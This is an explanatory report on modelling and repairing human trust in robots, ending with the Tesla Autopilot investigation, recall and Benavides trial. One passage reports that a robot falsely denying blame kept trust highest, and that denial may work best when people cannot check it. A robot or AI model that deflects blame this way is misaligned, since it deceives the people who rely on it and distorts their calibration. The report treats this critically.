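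The same uncertainty affects the weights. After 40 trials, average trust on the slider was 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were 70%, 80% and 90% reliable. If people's trust had stopped changing by then, the formula implies that they weighed failures between 1.4 and 2 times as heavily as successes. That would be evidence of a real bias against failure, unless people were just reluctant to move the slider all the way to the end.

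A low rating might also reflect how much harm a failure could do. A nurse who correctly expects 90 deliveries in 100 to succeed could still put her trust at 0.78 because the other ten might leave patients without insulin. Researchers would have to ask her separately about reliability to learn that she has judged the robot correctly. The experiment that Guo and Yang used to test their model included such a question.

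People did at least give higher trust ratings to more reliable aids. In Yang's study, ratings were about 1.3 points higher for each extra percentage point of reliability.

### Does it matter when failures come?

Because the model only adds up successes and failures, their order doesn't affect the final level of trust. If two of ten deliveries fail, in any order, the worker's trust ends at 0.60, given the same starting point and weights as before. Her trust drops to 0.14 and then recovers if the failures come first, and rises to 0.90 before falling if they come last. A questionnaire at the end of the shift should give the same score either way.

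The timing of a robot's failures seems to affect how people use it. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people work with a robot whose level of autonomy they could change, and scheduled its periods of low reliability at different points in the run. The drops in reliability affected people's trust, as well as when and how often they switched between levels of autonomy. Early drops led to different behaviour from later ones.

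Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) warn in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* that a rating taken at the end of a run can be misleading, because people tend to give too much weight to what happened first and last. A worker might remember the final failed delivery and forget the one before lunch. Some of the effect of timing may therefore come from how people remember the run, even if their trust during it changed much as the model predicts.

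Researchers disagree about when a failure damages trust most. In some experiments, a robot that failed at the end of a task lost more trust than one that failed early or halfway through. Rossi and colleagues, however, found that severe errors hurt trust more at the beginning. The effect of timing may therefore depend on how severe the error is.

Letting old experience fade is a simple way to make order matter in the model. Suppose both totals shrink by a tenth before each delivery. The worker whose two failures came first would finish with trust at 0.72, and the one whose failures came last would finish at 0.49. Fading would also help after the software update, since a first failure after 100 successes would take trust from almost 1 to 0.78. But fading would not explain Rossi's result, in which the early errors mattered most.

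Dekarske and colleagues tested how the order of an agent's capability levels affects trust. They had 80 people search a grid for odd circles alongside a software agent, which reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the circles it had found. This capability changed from trial to trial for one group and stayed the same for 21 trials at a time for the other. A model that predicted trust from only the agent's current capability had an average error of 0.097 for the first group and 0.062 for the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding information from earlier trials cut the errors to 0.067 and 0.048.

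Most of that improvement vanished when the researchers tested each group's model on the other group. The steady group's model had an error of 0.094 on the changeable group, and the changeable group's model did slightly worse on the steady group than the simple version had. What the models learned about trust over time seems partly specific to the order of events in each experiment.

In an analysis by Desai and colleagues, people's trust was more strongly tied to their own actions than to the robot's performance. A model of trust that uses only the machine's record would leave out those actions.

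### Testing the model on 39 people

Guo and Yang tested their model on data from an earlier experiment. Each of 39 people steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' pictures for threats. An automatic detector, which was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, told them whether it had found one. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

To predict one person's ratings, the researchers first estimated typical starting totals and weights from the other 38 people. They then adjusted these numbers to fit the person's first ten ratings. After that, the model received only one new rating every ten trials. Its predictions had an average error of 0.072, or about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for a newer model called OPTIMo.

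The comparison was somewhat unfair to OPTIMo, which normally also uses data on when a person takes over from the robot. Guo and Yang removed this feature to give all three models the same information. They also did not compare their model with the simplest guess, that trust stays where the person last reported it. Since trust tends to settle, that guess might be fairly accurate.

Asking people to rate their trust more often made the model's predictions more accurate. The error was 0.059 with a new rating every two trials and 0.085 with one every 25. To get the best predictions, a hospital would have to keep interrupting its nurses for ratings, which the model should help it avoid.

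### Believers, disbelievers and oscillators

The model predicted trust much more accurately for some people than for others. Guo and Yang grouped participants by their level of trust and the model's accuracy, and found three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust roughly as the model predicted. "Disbelievers" had very low trust throughout, and "oscillators" had trust that rose and fell in ways the model could not predict.

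*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same types among 45 people who searched 100 simulated houses with advice from a drone. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) repeated the threat-spotting task with 130 people and a less reliable detector, which was right 62% to 70% of the time.

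| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Average prediction error | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.243 |
| Weight of a success, w_s | 2.21 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Weight of a failure, w_f | 1.88 | 6.48 | 0.07 |
| Followed the detector without checking | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Average total score, out of 1,500 | 1,082 | 963 | 1,087 |

The largest group gave successes slightly more weight than failures, although Guo and Yang had found the opposite for most people. A failure could still change this group's trust more than a success, because their trust was above 0.5. Failures weighed more on average across all 130 people, but only because of the disbelievers.

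Their trust also changed much less after each trial than in the worked example. The average starting totals in this group were 232 and 128, so a single trial added relatively little. With these averages, 100 trials with a 66% reliable detector would raise trust from 0.64 to only about 0.66. Perhaps no individual behaved like the average, but for many of these people, first impressions probably counted for more than anything the detector did.

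The disbelievers' caution lowered their scores. They checked the pictures more often, which left less time for steering, and they did not detect threats significantly better than anyone else. The extra checking might have been worthwhile in a task with a larger penalty for missing a threat.

The oscillators are harder to interpret. Their ratings swung widely, but they followed the detector about as often as the largest group did and scored just as well. Perhaps they often changed their minds without acting on it, or perhaps they just moved the slider more freely. In the model, successes and failures had almost no effect on their ratings, and the swings counted as noise.

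These types also depend on how the researchers sort people. Since prediction error was one of the two sorting criteria, anyone the model predicts badly is likely to be classed as an oscillator. Chung and Yang mention two other studies that used different criteria, and each found two types.

It would be useful to know a person's type before they start work. Chung and Yang tried to predict it from seven traits, including extraversion, neuroticism and high expectations of automation, and were right 70% of the time. Labelling every participant a Bayesian decision maker would also be right 70% of the time, but would never identify a disbeliever.

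### Newer models

Later models have not clearly improved on the error that Guo and Yang reported in 2020.

| Model | People | Task | Average error (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Yang | 39 | Spotting threats | 0.072 |
| Bhat and colleagues | 45 | Searching houses | 0.127 |
| Chung and Yang | 130 | Spotting threats | 0.078 |
| Dekarske and colleagues | 80 | Searching a grid | 0.067 and 0.048 |

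The figures are only a rough guide, because the tasks and the number of ratings used for each model differed. Dekarske and colleagues also stretched each person's ratings to fill the whole scale before fitting their model. The house search was harder to score because the drone had to balance the risk of injury against lost time, and its advice was not simply right or wrong.

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) estimates trust from people's behaviour rather than their ratings. In its simulation, a robot arm collected objects from grocery shelves, and a supervisor could interrupt the arm if it seemed about to fail. The paper assumes that trust is always either high or low, and uses the behaviour of 33 people to estimate how likely trust was to switch after each event.

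A failure on an easy object turned high trust into low trust with a probability of 0.71, compared with 0.33 for a failure on a hard one. Only successes on hard objects did much to restore trust, with a probability of 0.64. That figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.27, because low trust was fairly rare in the experiment. The researchers give no prediction error to compare with the others, but their trust estimates rose with people's survey answers.

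Supervisors' behaviour was a poor guide to their trust when the task was easy. They let the robot handle easy objects at least 97% of the time, whatever their estimated trust. They let it handle hard objects 94% of the time when their estimated trust was high, and 43% when it was low. An engineer who watched only easy tasks could therefore miss a large difference in trust between two supervisors.

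The two-state model and Guo and Yang's model make different predictions about the worker whose robot got worse after an update. In Guo and Yang's model, 100 successes protect her trust against the next failure. In the two-state model, only her present state matters, so a failure on an easy delivery is as likely to destroy her trust after 100 successes as after one. Both models are based on experiments in which the machine's reliability never changed, so neither has been tested on such a change, where they disagree most.

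## Does the kind of failure matter, and can trust be repaired?

In Guo and Yang's model, every failure counts the same, whether the medicine robot drops a tray, stops in a corridor or brings a patient someone else's pills. People may judge these failures differently. Their trust may also depend on what the robot does next. Designers can program it to apologise, explain, deny responsibility or promise to do better. Researchers call such attempts trust repair.

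### Betting on a robot

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 326 people recruited online to bet on whether a robot arm would put a plastic bottle in a bin. Each participant started with 10 dollars. Before each video of the robot, they staked 2 dollars on either the robot or a fair coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. Anyone who bet on the robot presumably expected it to succeed at least half the time. The researchers counted confidence in the robot as positive and confidence in the coin as negative, so scores ranged from −5 to 5.

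Each person's first video showed a failure, the same failure followed by a success, or just a success. There were five kinds of failure, which made 11 groups of about 30 people each.

| What the robot did | Change in score after the failure | Change if the robot then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds, then gave up | −2.46 | +1.60 |
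| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Threw away a reusable flask | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Succeeded straight away | | +1.31 |

Physical failures lowered the score most, and choosing the wrong object lowered it less. The evidence is weak, because the difference among the five failures narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests, and the gap between the failed grip and the freeze is smaller than its margin of error. The flask result also reflects a misunderstanding, since 42% of the people who saw that mistake thought the robot had done its job.

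The damage faded quickly. Everyone then watched two successes, after which 95% chose the robot with a confidence of at least 3, although no money depended on this last choice. People whose first video had ended in failure still scored lower, 3.88 on average, compared with 4.58 for everyone else.

If the pattern holds outside these videos, it is worrying for hospitals. A robot that smoothly delivers the wrong drug makes the type of error that reduced trust in the robot arm least, though it could do far more harm than a robot that can't pick up the tray. One participant who had watched the stapler go into the bin still believed in the robot's abilities, but was unsure it would pick the right item.

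Betting gives people a reason to answer honestly, which a questionnaire does not. However, it measures perceived reliability. Violette and colleagues chose it partly because it doesn't require people to feel vulnerable, whereas trust, as Lee and See define it, does.

### Failures that the robot acknowledges

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people, mostly students and university staff, each solve six shape puzzles with a physical robot, taking turns to place the pieces. The robot worked properly on the first puzzle but failed during the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it were holding it.

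The researchers also varied the robot's scripted response to the failure, which they call its "awareness". With no awareness, it carried on in silence. With partial awareness, it apologised, said something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing. With full awareness, it named the fault and apologised, then corrected any piece it had misplaced or failed to grip.

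Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 after the faultless puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. The type of failure, the robot's response and the combination of the two all affected trust (p < 0.001 for each). When the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to grip one, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the problem than if it stayed silent, but showing full awareness of the problem was not reliably better than showing partial awareness. When the robot had frozen, neither level of awareness made a measurable difference to trust.

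People who saw all three failures ranked freezing as the mildest, but in the betting study it was the second most damaging. This is probably because the robot in the puzzle task placed its piece after the pause, while the arm in the video did not finish its task. When the arm froze and then succeeded, people's confidence in it rose. People may therefore care more about whether the job gets done than about the kind of fault.

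Silence also left some people unsure who had made the mistake. One participant said a misplaced piece "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". A nurse who finds the wrong drug on a tray might similarly doubt her own memory of the prescription.

The paper's abstract says that trust fell less when the same failure recurred than when the failures varied, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). The robot did seem less intelligent to people who saw varied failures, after the second failure. Only 18 people saw the same failure three times, six for each type of failure, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in trust.

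Trust after a failure also depended on the previous failure, and tended to be lower if that earlier failure had been mild rather than severe. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that a mild first failure leads people to expect only mild ones.

The experiment can't show which part of the robot's response helped, because every acknowledgement came with an apology and full awareness usually also came with a correction. The experimenters also told people beforehand that the robot could detect some of its own mistakes, which may have made its silence seem worse.

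### A sad face and an apology

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) focused on apologies. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm, a small screen and a speaker. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall they were building, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. In each task the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face, then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 at each stage.

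| | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Before working with the robot | 65.3 | |
| After a success and a happy face | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After a sad face and an apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

Trust recovered by 44% of the amount it had fallen in the fetching task, and by 38% in the counting task. But all 30 students received the apology, so we don't know how much trust would have recovered without one. Their annoyance might have faded within a few minutes, or they might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. In one place, the paper also describes the repair as an apology "in addition to one retry". If the robot tried again before the students gave their ratings, some of the recovery could be due to better performance.

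An apology also has an advantage on this questionnaire because several of the 14 items are about whether the robot is friendly, supportive, pleasant and good at communicating. A student could rate the robot highly on these items and still not expect it to bring the right brick. In the fetching task, the apology brought ratings for warmth back to the high 70s, but ratings for competence and consistency only to the low 60s.

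The students became less willing to rely on the robot as it failed more times. After one failure and apology, 90% would have given it another chance at a similar task, but after two only 63% would. Several of those with negative attitudes towards robots said that on a noisy building site they would prefer immediate action to an apology.

### Explanations and denials

Mangalindan and colleagues compared four messages in an online simulation of their medicine-delivery task. Their analysis covers 16 people, who each completed 60 trials. A robot sent out alone, rather than steered by hand, succeeded 75% of the time. If it failed, it gave one of these messages:

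- a short explanation, such as that it had mixed up the room numbers
- a long explanation, such as that a smudge on its cameras had confused it and a staff member had now cleaned the lens
- an apology with a promise that the mistake would not happen again
- a denial, such as that the room information had been wrong

As in the grocery-shelf study, the researchers used people's choices to estimate how likely trust was to switch between high and low.

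| What happened | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, then denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Failure, then short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure, then long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Denial was best at preserving high trust, perhaps because it gave people something else to blame. The long explanation was best at restoring low trust, though only about half as effective as a successful delivery.

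These estimates rest on few failures. Even if all 16 people had sent the robot out every time, there would have been only about 240 failures, or 60 for each message. The paper gives no margins of error, and the gap between 0.10 and 0.04 could come from a handful of trials. Every failure came with a message, so we can't tell whether an apology was better than saying nothing.

Each trial also featured a robot with a different name, so a worker never again met a robot that had made a promise. Any repaired trust was therefore in the fleet rather than in an individual robot.

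### After repeated mistakes

In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested whether a robot could repair trust through apologies, denials, explanations or promises. The robot picked boxes in a simulated warehouse, and a person checked their serial numbers. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), 240 people took part, and none of the four strategies fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after three mistakes.

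Denials were consistently the least effective, although in the hospital experiment they had been the best way to keep trust high. This may be because the warehouse workers could see from the serial numbers that the robot was wrong, while the hospital worker had no way to check whether the room information was at fault. A denial may therefore work best when nobody can find out whether it is true. Mangalindan and colleagues advise designers against using denials when the robot is to blame.

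*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) acknowledges that the experiment measured trustworthiness only once, so it can't show how each mistake changed people's opinions. A related experiment measured trust after every mistake and found that the repairs made a significant difference only after the second mistake. *When Robots Say No* (2025) adds that the mistakes may have come too close together for trust to recover between them.

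Esterwood and Robert (2023) concluded in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* that the effectiveness of apologies and denials also depends on how much of a mind a person sees in the robot. They ran a version of the task with 400 people in which the robot picked the wrong box three times out of ten. They had expected an apology to sound insincere to someone who thinks a robot can't feel regret. Making a robot look more human may not solve this problem, because in another of their experiments people saw less integrity in a human-like robot that apologised, denied or promised than in a machine-like one that did the same.

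In *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues studied ways to repair trust after a robot fails repeatedly. According to Tabatabaei and colleagues, the study found that trust fell further when a robot promised to improve and then failed again than when it had said nothing.

The best evidence on what repair adds comes from studies that include a group with no repair, which the construction and hospital experiments lacked. Esterwood and Robert combined 22 such studies with 3,763 participants, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect of repair "so small that it's not practically meaningful". The 44% recovery in the construction study may therefore have come more from time or repeated questioning than from the apology.

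A robot can also repair trust by compensating people for its failures. This was the most effective repair in *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), where people worked with a robot that repeatedly let them down. The reason for the failure also matters. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) reports that an explanation restored people's belief in a partner's ability, benevolence and integrity after an error, but only their belief in its ability after a deliberate choice. A nurse might forgive the robot more readily for missing a room by accident than for skipping it to save battery power.

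### Public trust in robotaxis

After a robotaxi crash, a company has to deal with the trust of many people who have never ridden in its cars. In October 2023, for example, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Three years later, Americans seem to be becoming more open to robotaxis, although many are still not ready to let a car do all the driving, according to *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026).

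Local surveys also find considerable caution. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) covers 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed between February and May 2026. Most doubted that driverless car services were safe, and only 5% had recently used one. Ardary (2026) reports in *Poll* that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

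YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners feel uncomfortable with the cars but tend to expect them to be as safe as human-driven ones one day.

None of these figures measures how much trust a particular crash destroyed. To find out, pollsters would have to ask the same questions before and after the crash and account for anything else that changed in between. Most people learn about robotaxis from other people or the news, where a crash gets far more attention than thousands of uneventful trips. They may hear about nearly every serious failure and very few successes, so their trust could stay low even if the cars were improving.

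### Repair without improvement

The main objection to trust repair is that an apology can restore trust without making the machine more reliable. In the hospital experiment, robots promised that a mistake would not happen again, and the long explanations described how staff had fixed or were fixing the problem. The chance of success stayed at 75% throughout.

The scoring rules show what the extra trust could cost. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand earned 30. On average, sending the robot alone was therefore worth

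$$0.75\times 50-0.25\times 100=12.5\ \text{points}$$

which is 17.5 fewer than steering it. A robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to break even. People in the high-trust state sent the robot alone for at least 91% of deliveries, compared with about half in the low-trust state. A message that moved someone from low trust to high would therefore have cost them about eight points per delivery. Handing over the job may still have been sensible for the participants, since it saved them effort and they received 12 dollars whatever they scored. In a real hospital, the lost points would be missed medicines.

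However, repair is right when a failure has made people trust a machine too little. Suppose the robot succeeds 95% of the time. Under the same scoring rules, sending it alone would be worth 42.5 points on average, and a worker who insisted on steering would score less. Her low trust could also last, because she would see few of the successes that might change her mind. In the hospital model, trust that was low before a manual delivery always stayed low after it, so her trust would never recover if she always steered. If she sent the robot alone half the time, and each success had a 21% chance of restoring her trust, recovery would take about ten deliveries on average.

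Esterwood and Robert warn that people often stop using a robot after early errors, even though it may be able to learn from its mistakes. Similarly, Slotkin (2026) argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that people's inflated view of their own driving is slowing the adoption of autonomous vehicles that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. If that estimate is right, undertrust can also lead to deaths.

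The reply is sound, but it justifies repairing trust only up to the machine's real reliability. Suppose a robot completes 75 of every 100 deliveries. If a failure has left one nurse expecting 50, a message that brings her back to 75 improves her calibration. A colleague may still expect 75 after the failure, and the same message would mislead her if it raised her estimate to 90. A designer who doesn't know what each nurse expects can't tell which effect the message will have.

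Some responses to a failure give people better grounds for trust than others. If staff have cleaned a dirty lens, telling the nurse gives her a reason to expect fewer failures. A robot that detects and corrects its own mistakes is more useful than one that doesn't, so it deserves some of the trust it gains. An apology alone gives her little reason to expect the next delivery to arrive, though it may alert her that this one failed.

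Designers can also lower people's trust in a robot. Naderi and colleagues describe "trust dampening", in which a robot displays its limitations or a confidence score to keep people from relying on it too much. The medicine robot could show a warning before a difficult round, even after a long run of successes, because that is when the nurse is least likely to expect a failure.

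## What harm follows when designers misjudge how far people will trust a system?

Designers have to predict how people will treat a machine both on the first day and after months of good performance. When they get this wrong, the harm can be much worse than a lost tray of medicine. The best-documented case is Autopilot, the driver-assistance system in Tesla's cars. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed a long investigation of it in April 2024.

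### What the investigators found

Autopilot combines two functions. One holds a set speed and slows for the vehicle in front, and the other, Autosteer, keeps the car in its lane. Tesla classes the combination as Level 2 automation, which means the driver must watch the road constantly and take over when necessary.

NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Investigators excluded 489, mostly because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was off. They sorted the other 467 into three groups.

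| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver switched Autosteer off by accident and the car left its lane | 111 | 0 |

The 13 fatal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes one in Virginia in July 2023, when a Model Y travelling at highway speed struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. In North Carolina that March, another Model Y hit and seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the tractor-trailer in time to avoid it, and could have avoided the child or at least hit them less hard.

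Investigators had enough data on 109 of the frontal crashes to work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

So in 59 of the 109, the driver had at least five seconds. A car doing 70 miles an hour covers about 155 metres in that time. If the driver takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard on a dry road, at 7 m/s², the car stops in about 117 metres, almost 40 metres short of a stationary obstacle. With only three seconds' warning, it would still hit the obstacle, but at about 40 miles an hour instead of 70, and with a third of the energy.

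Few of the drivers did so. In the 135 incidents where the car's records showed how the driver responded, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

These percentages cover only drivers who crashed. The sample excludes drivers who looked up in time and braked, so we cannot use it to estimate how often Autopilot users stop watching the road. The published analysis also includes no comparable figures for cars driven manually, and distracted drivers in those cars hit visible obstacles too.

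### How a capable system leads to a crash

The problem starts when a system performs well. On a clear motorway, Autopilot steers and keeps its distance from other cars for miles, and each uneventful trip gives the driver more reason to expect the next one to go well. In Guo and Yang's model, a long run of such trips brings trust close to its maximum.

The driver must now watch a machine that rarely needs help. People do this badly and can slip into what Parasuraman and Riley call misuse. A driver may glance at a phone for two seconds, find that nothing bad has happened, and look for longer next time.

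A good check on drivers' attention could interrupt this, but NHTSA judged Autopilot's to be weak. The design also gave drivers some reason not to steer, because the wheel resisted when they tried to adjust the car's course, and a firm enough push switched Autosteer off. Rival systems that the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it may lead drivers to overestimate the system.

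Then the car meets something it can't detect or plan around, such as a lorry crossing its path. Neither the system nor the driver reacts, so the car hits it at full speed. This explains why the frontal crashes were so severe.

Each step makes the next more likely, and a little arithmetic shows why improving the machine may not help. Roughly,

$$\text{crashes}=\text{hazards the system cannot handle}\times\text{share of them that the driver misses}$$

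Suppose a mediocre system meets 100 such hazards in 100,000 miles, and its wary drivers miss 2% of them, causing two crashes. A better system meets only 20 over the same distance, but its drivers have relaxed and miss 20%, causing four crashes. These figures are invented, but they show how a more capable system could crash twice as often. A designer who assumed that drivers would stay as attentive as before would have predicted 0.4 crashes.

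NHTSA blamed the combination of a "weak driver engagement system" and permissive operating capabilities. It said this combination created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected the system to do and what it could do, which trust researchers call overtrust.

The evidence for that diagnosis is indirect. Investigators could see from the logs when a driver braked, but not what the driver believed. Some drivers may have been exhausted, or too absorbed in a message to have any view about the car. The agency inferred the gap from the crash patterns, its own test drives, comparisons with other manufacturers and the opinions of its human-factors specialists. Why a driver stopped looking may matter less to designers than to psychologists, since the driver needs an interruption either way.

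The two smaller groups of crashes involve other mistakes about what the car was doing. In the accidental switch-offs, a push on the wheel turned off Autosteer but left the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators examined closely, 43 happened less than five seconds after the switch-off. Even an accurate opinion of Autosteer did not help drivers when it was off. The crashes on slippery roads look more like a failure of what Lee and See call specificity, because drivers applied the trust they had formed on dry roads to conditions outside Tesla's recommendations.

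### The drivers had passed the test

While Autosteer was on, Tesla's cars checked for signs that the driver was engaged, chiefly by sensing force on the steering wheel, and gave warnings if they found none. According to NHTSA, the drivers who crashed did so "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria".

So the software did what its specification required. The error was in the specification's assumption that a driver who satisfies the check is ready to take over. A driver can satisfy a force sensor by resting a hand on the wheel while reading a message. Unlike the missing assumption about the warehouse robot's walls, this one could not have been found by a program that builds controllers, because it was about how people behave. Designers could only find out that it was false by watching drivers.

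A hand on the wheel may at first have been a reliable sign that the driver was watching the road. New owners, nervous about letting a car steer, probably do both, so a trial with them might have found that the check worked well. As their trust grows, they keep a hand on the wheel because the system requires it, but they look away from the road more often because nothing prevents it. The check then no longer shows whether they are paying attention, even though the software hasn't changed.

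### What the crash counts leave open

None of this shows whether Autopilot made driving more or less dangerous overall. For that we would need to know how many miles people drove with it on, and how often the same people would have crashed on the same roads without it. The 211 frontal crashes would be one every 4.7 million miles if people drove a billion miles with Autopilot on, and one every 24 million if they drove five billion. Either rate would have to be compared with the rate on similar roads, because motorways, where lane-keeping works best, have fewer crashes per mile than other roads.

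The count of crashes is uncertain too. A Tesla reports a crash automatically only if it has a mobile signal and its antenna survives, and the company mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. According to NHTSA, airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that police record. Investigators found crashes with Autopilot on that the cars had not reported to Tesla. Other manufacturers mostly wait for customers to file a claim, so they probably miss even more crashes, and comparing brands by reported crashes alone would be unfair to Tesla.

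When Autopilot prevented a crash, such as by braking for a stopped car while the driver was daydreaming, nobody filed a report. The agency did not claim to have measured the system's net effect. It relied on the circumstances of individual crashes, and found a defect because attentive drivers would have avoided a recurring type of crash. That finding does not establish whether Autopilot prevents more deaths than it causes.

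Outsiders have less evidence than the agency did. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model Y that left a Missouri motorway in April 2025 and hit a guardrail. Local reports treated the crash as an ordinary accident, but Tesla's filing recorded that driver assistance had been on within 30 seconds of the impact and that the car had been travelling at 73 miles an hour before it. Tesla had redacted the filing's account of what happened. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further cases from similar filings. A record that the system was on doesn't show that it caused the crash or that the driver had stopped paying attention.

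### The recall

On 12 December 2023, after discussions with the agency, Tesla recalled every car it had built with Autopilot, just over two million. Tesla accepted in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Electrek (2024) reports that Tesla said in the same filing that it disagreed with the agency's findings.

The remedy was a software update. Tesla's list of measures, which Teslarati quotes, includes more prominent visual alerts, a simpler way to switch Autosteer on and off, and extra checks on the driver when the car is off the motorway or near traffic lights or stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose Autosteer. Which measures a car got depended on its hardware.

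NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, as having received the update by the end of 2025. This figure doesn't measure whether drivers now watch the road.

Within months, the agency closed its investigation and, on the same day, opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three types in cars that already had the update. It also reports that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. Leaving these choices to drivers makes little sense when the problem is their judgement about their own attention. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), the agency's tests found that the update made no difference to how driver warnings began when the cabin camera was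 covered.

Twenty crashes in about four and a half months is roughly four a month, compared with about 17 a month for the same three groups in the last year of the original analysis. That drop of about three-quarters is very weak evidence that the recall prevented crashes. Cars received the update gradually, so for part of that time many could not have had a "post-remedy" crash. Some reports may have come in late, and nobody outside Tesla knows how far people drove with Autosteer on in either period. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion by late 2026, so whether stronger warnings changed drivers' behaviour remains unknown.

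### Benavides v. Tesla

A Miami jury considered one crash in detail. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

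In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

Electrek argues in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* that Tesla's marketing led McGee to believe Autopilot would prevent a crash. Electrek is openly critical of Tesla, but if it is right about McGee, his case is evidence of what a driver expected as well as how he behaved, and the agency's logs could not show expectations. Tesla responded after the verdict that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and that no car on sale in 2019 would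 have prevented the crash. People also reach for dropped phones in cars with no automation, so doing so does not by itself show that a driver trusted the system too much.

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed. In its earlier motion to her, Tesla had argued that the verdict lacked reliable expert evidence and that the claims of defective design failed as a matter of law. Several groups filed briefs on its side in July:

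- The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible, and denies that Tesla did anything reprehensible enough to punish.
- Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would reduce the total to about $170 million.
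- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) summarises a brief against any legal duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features".

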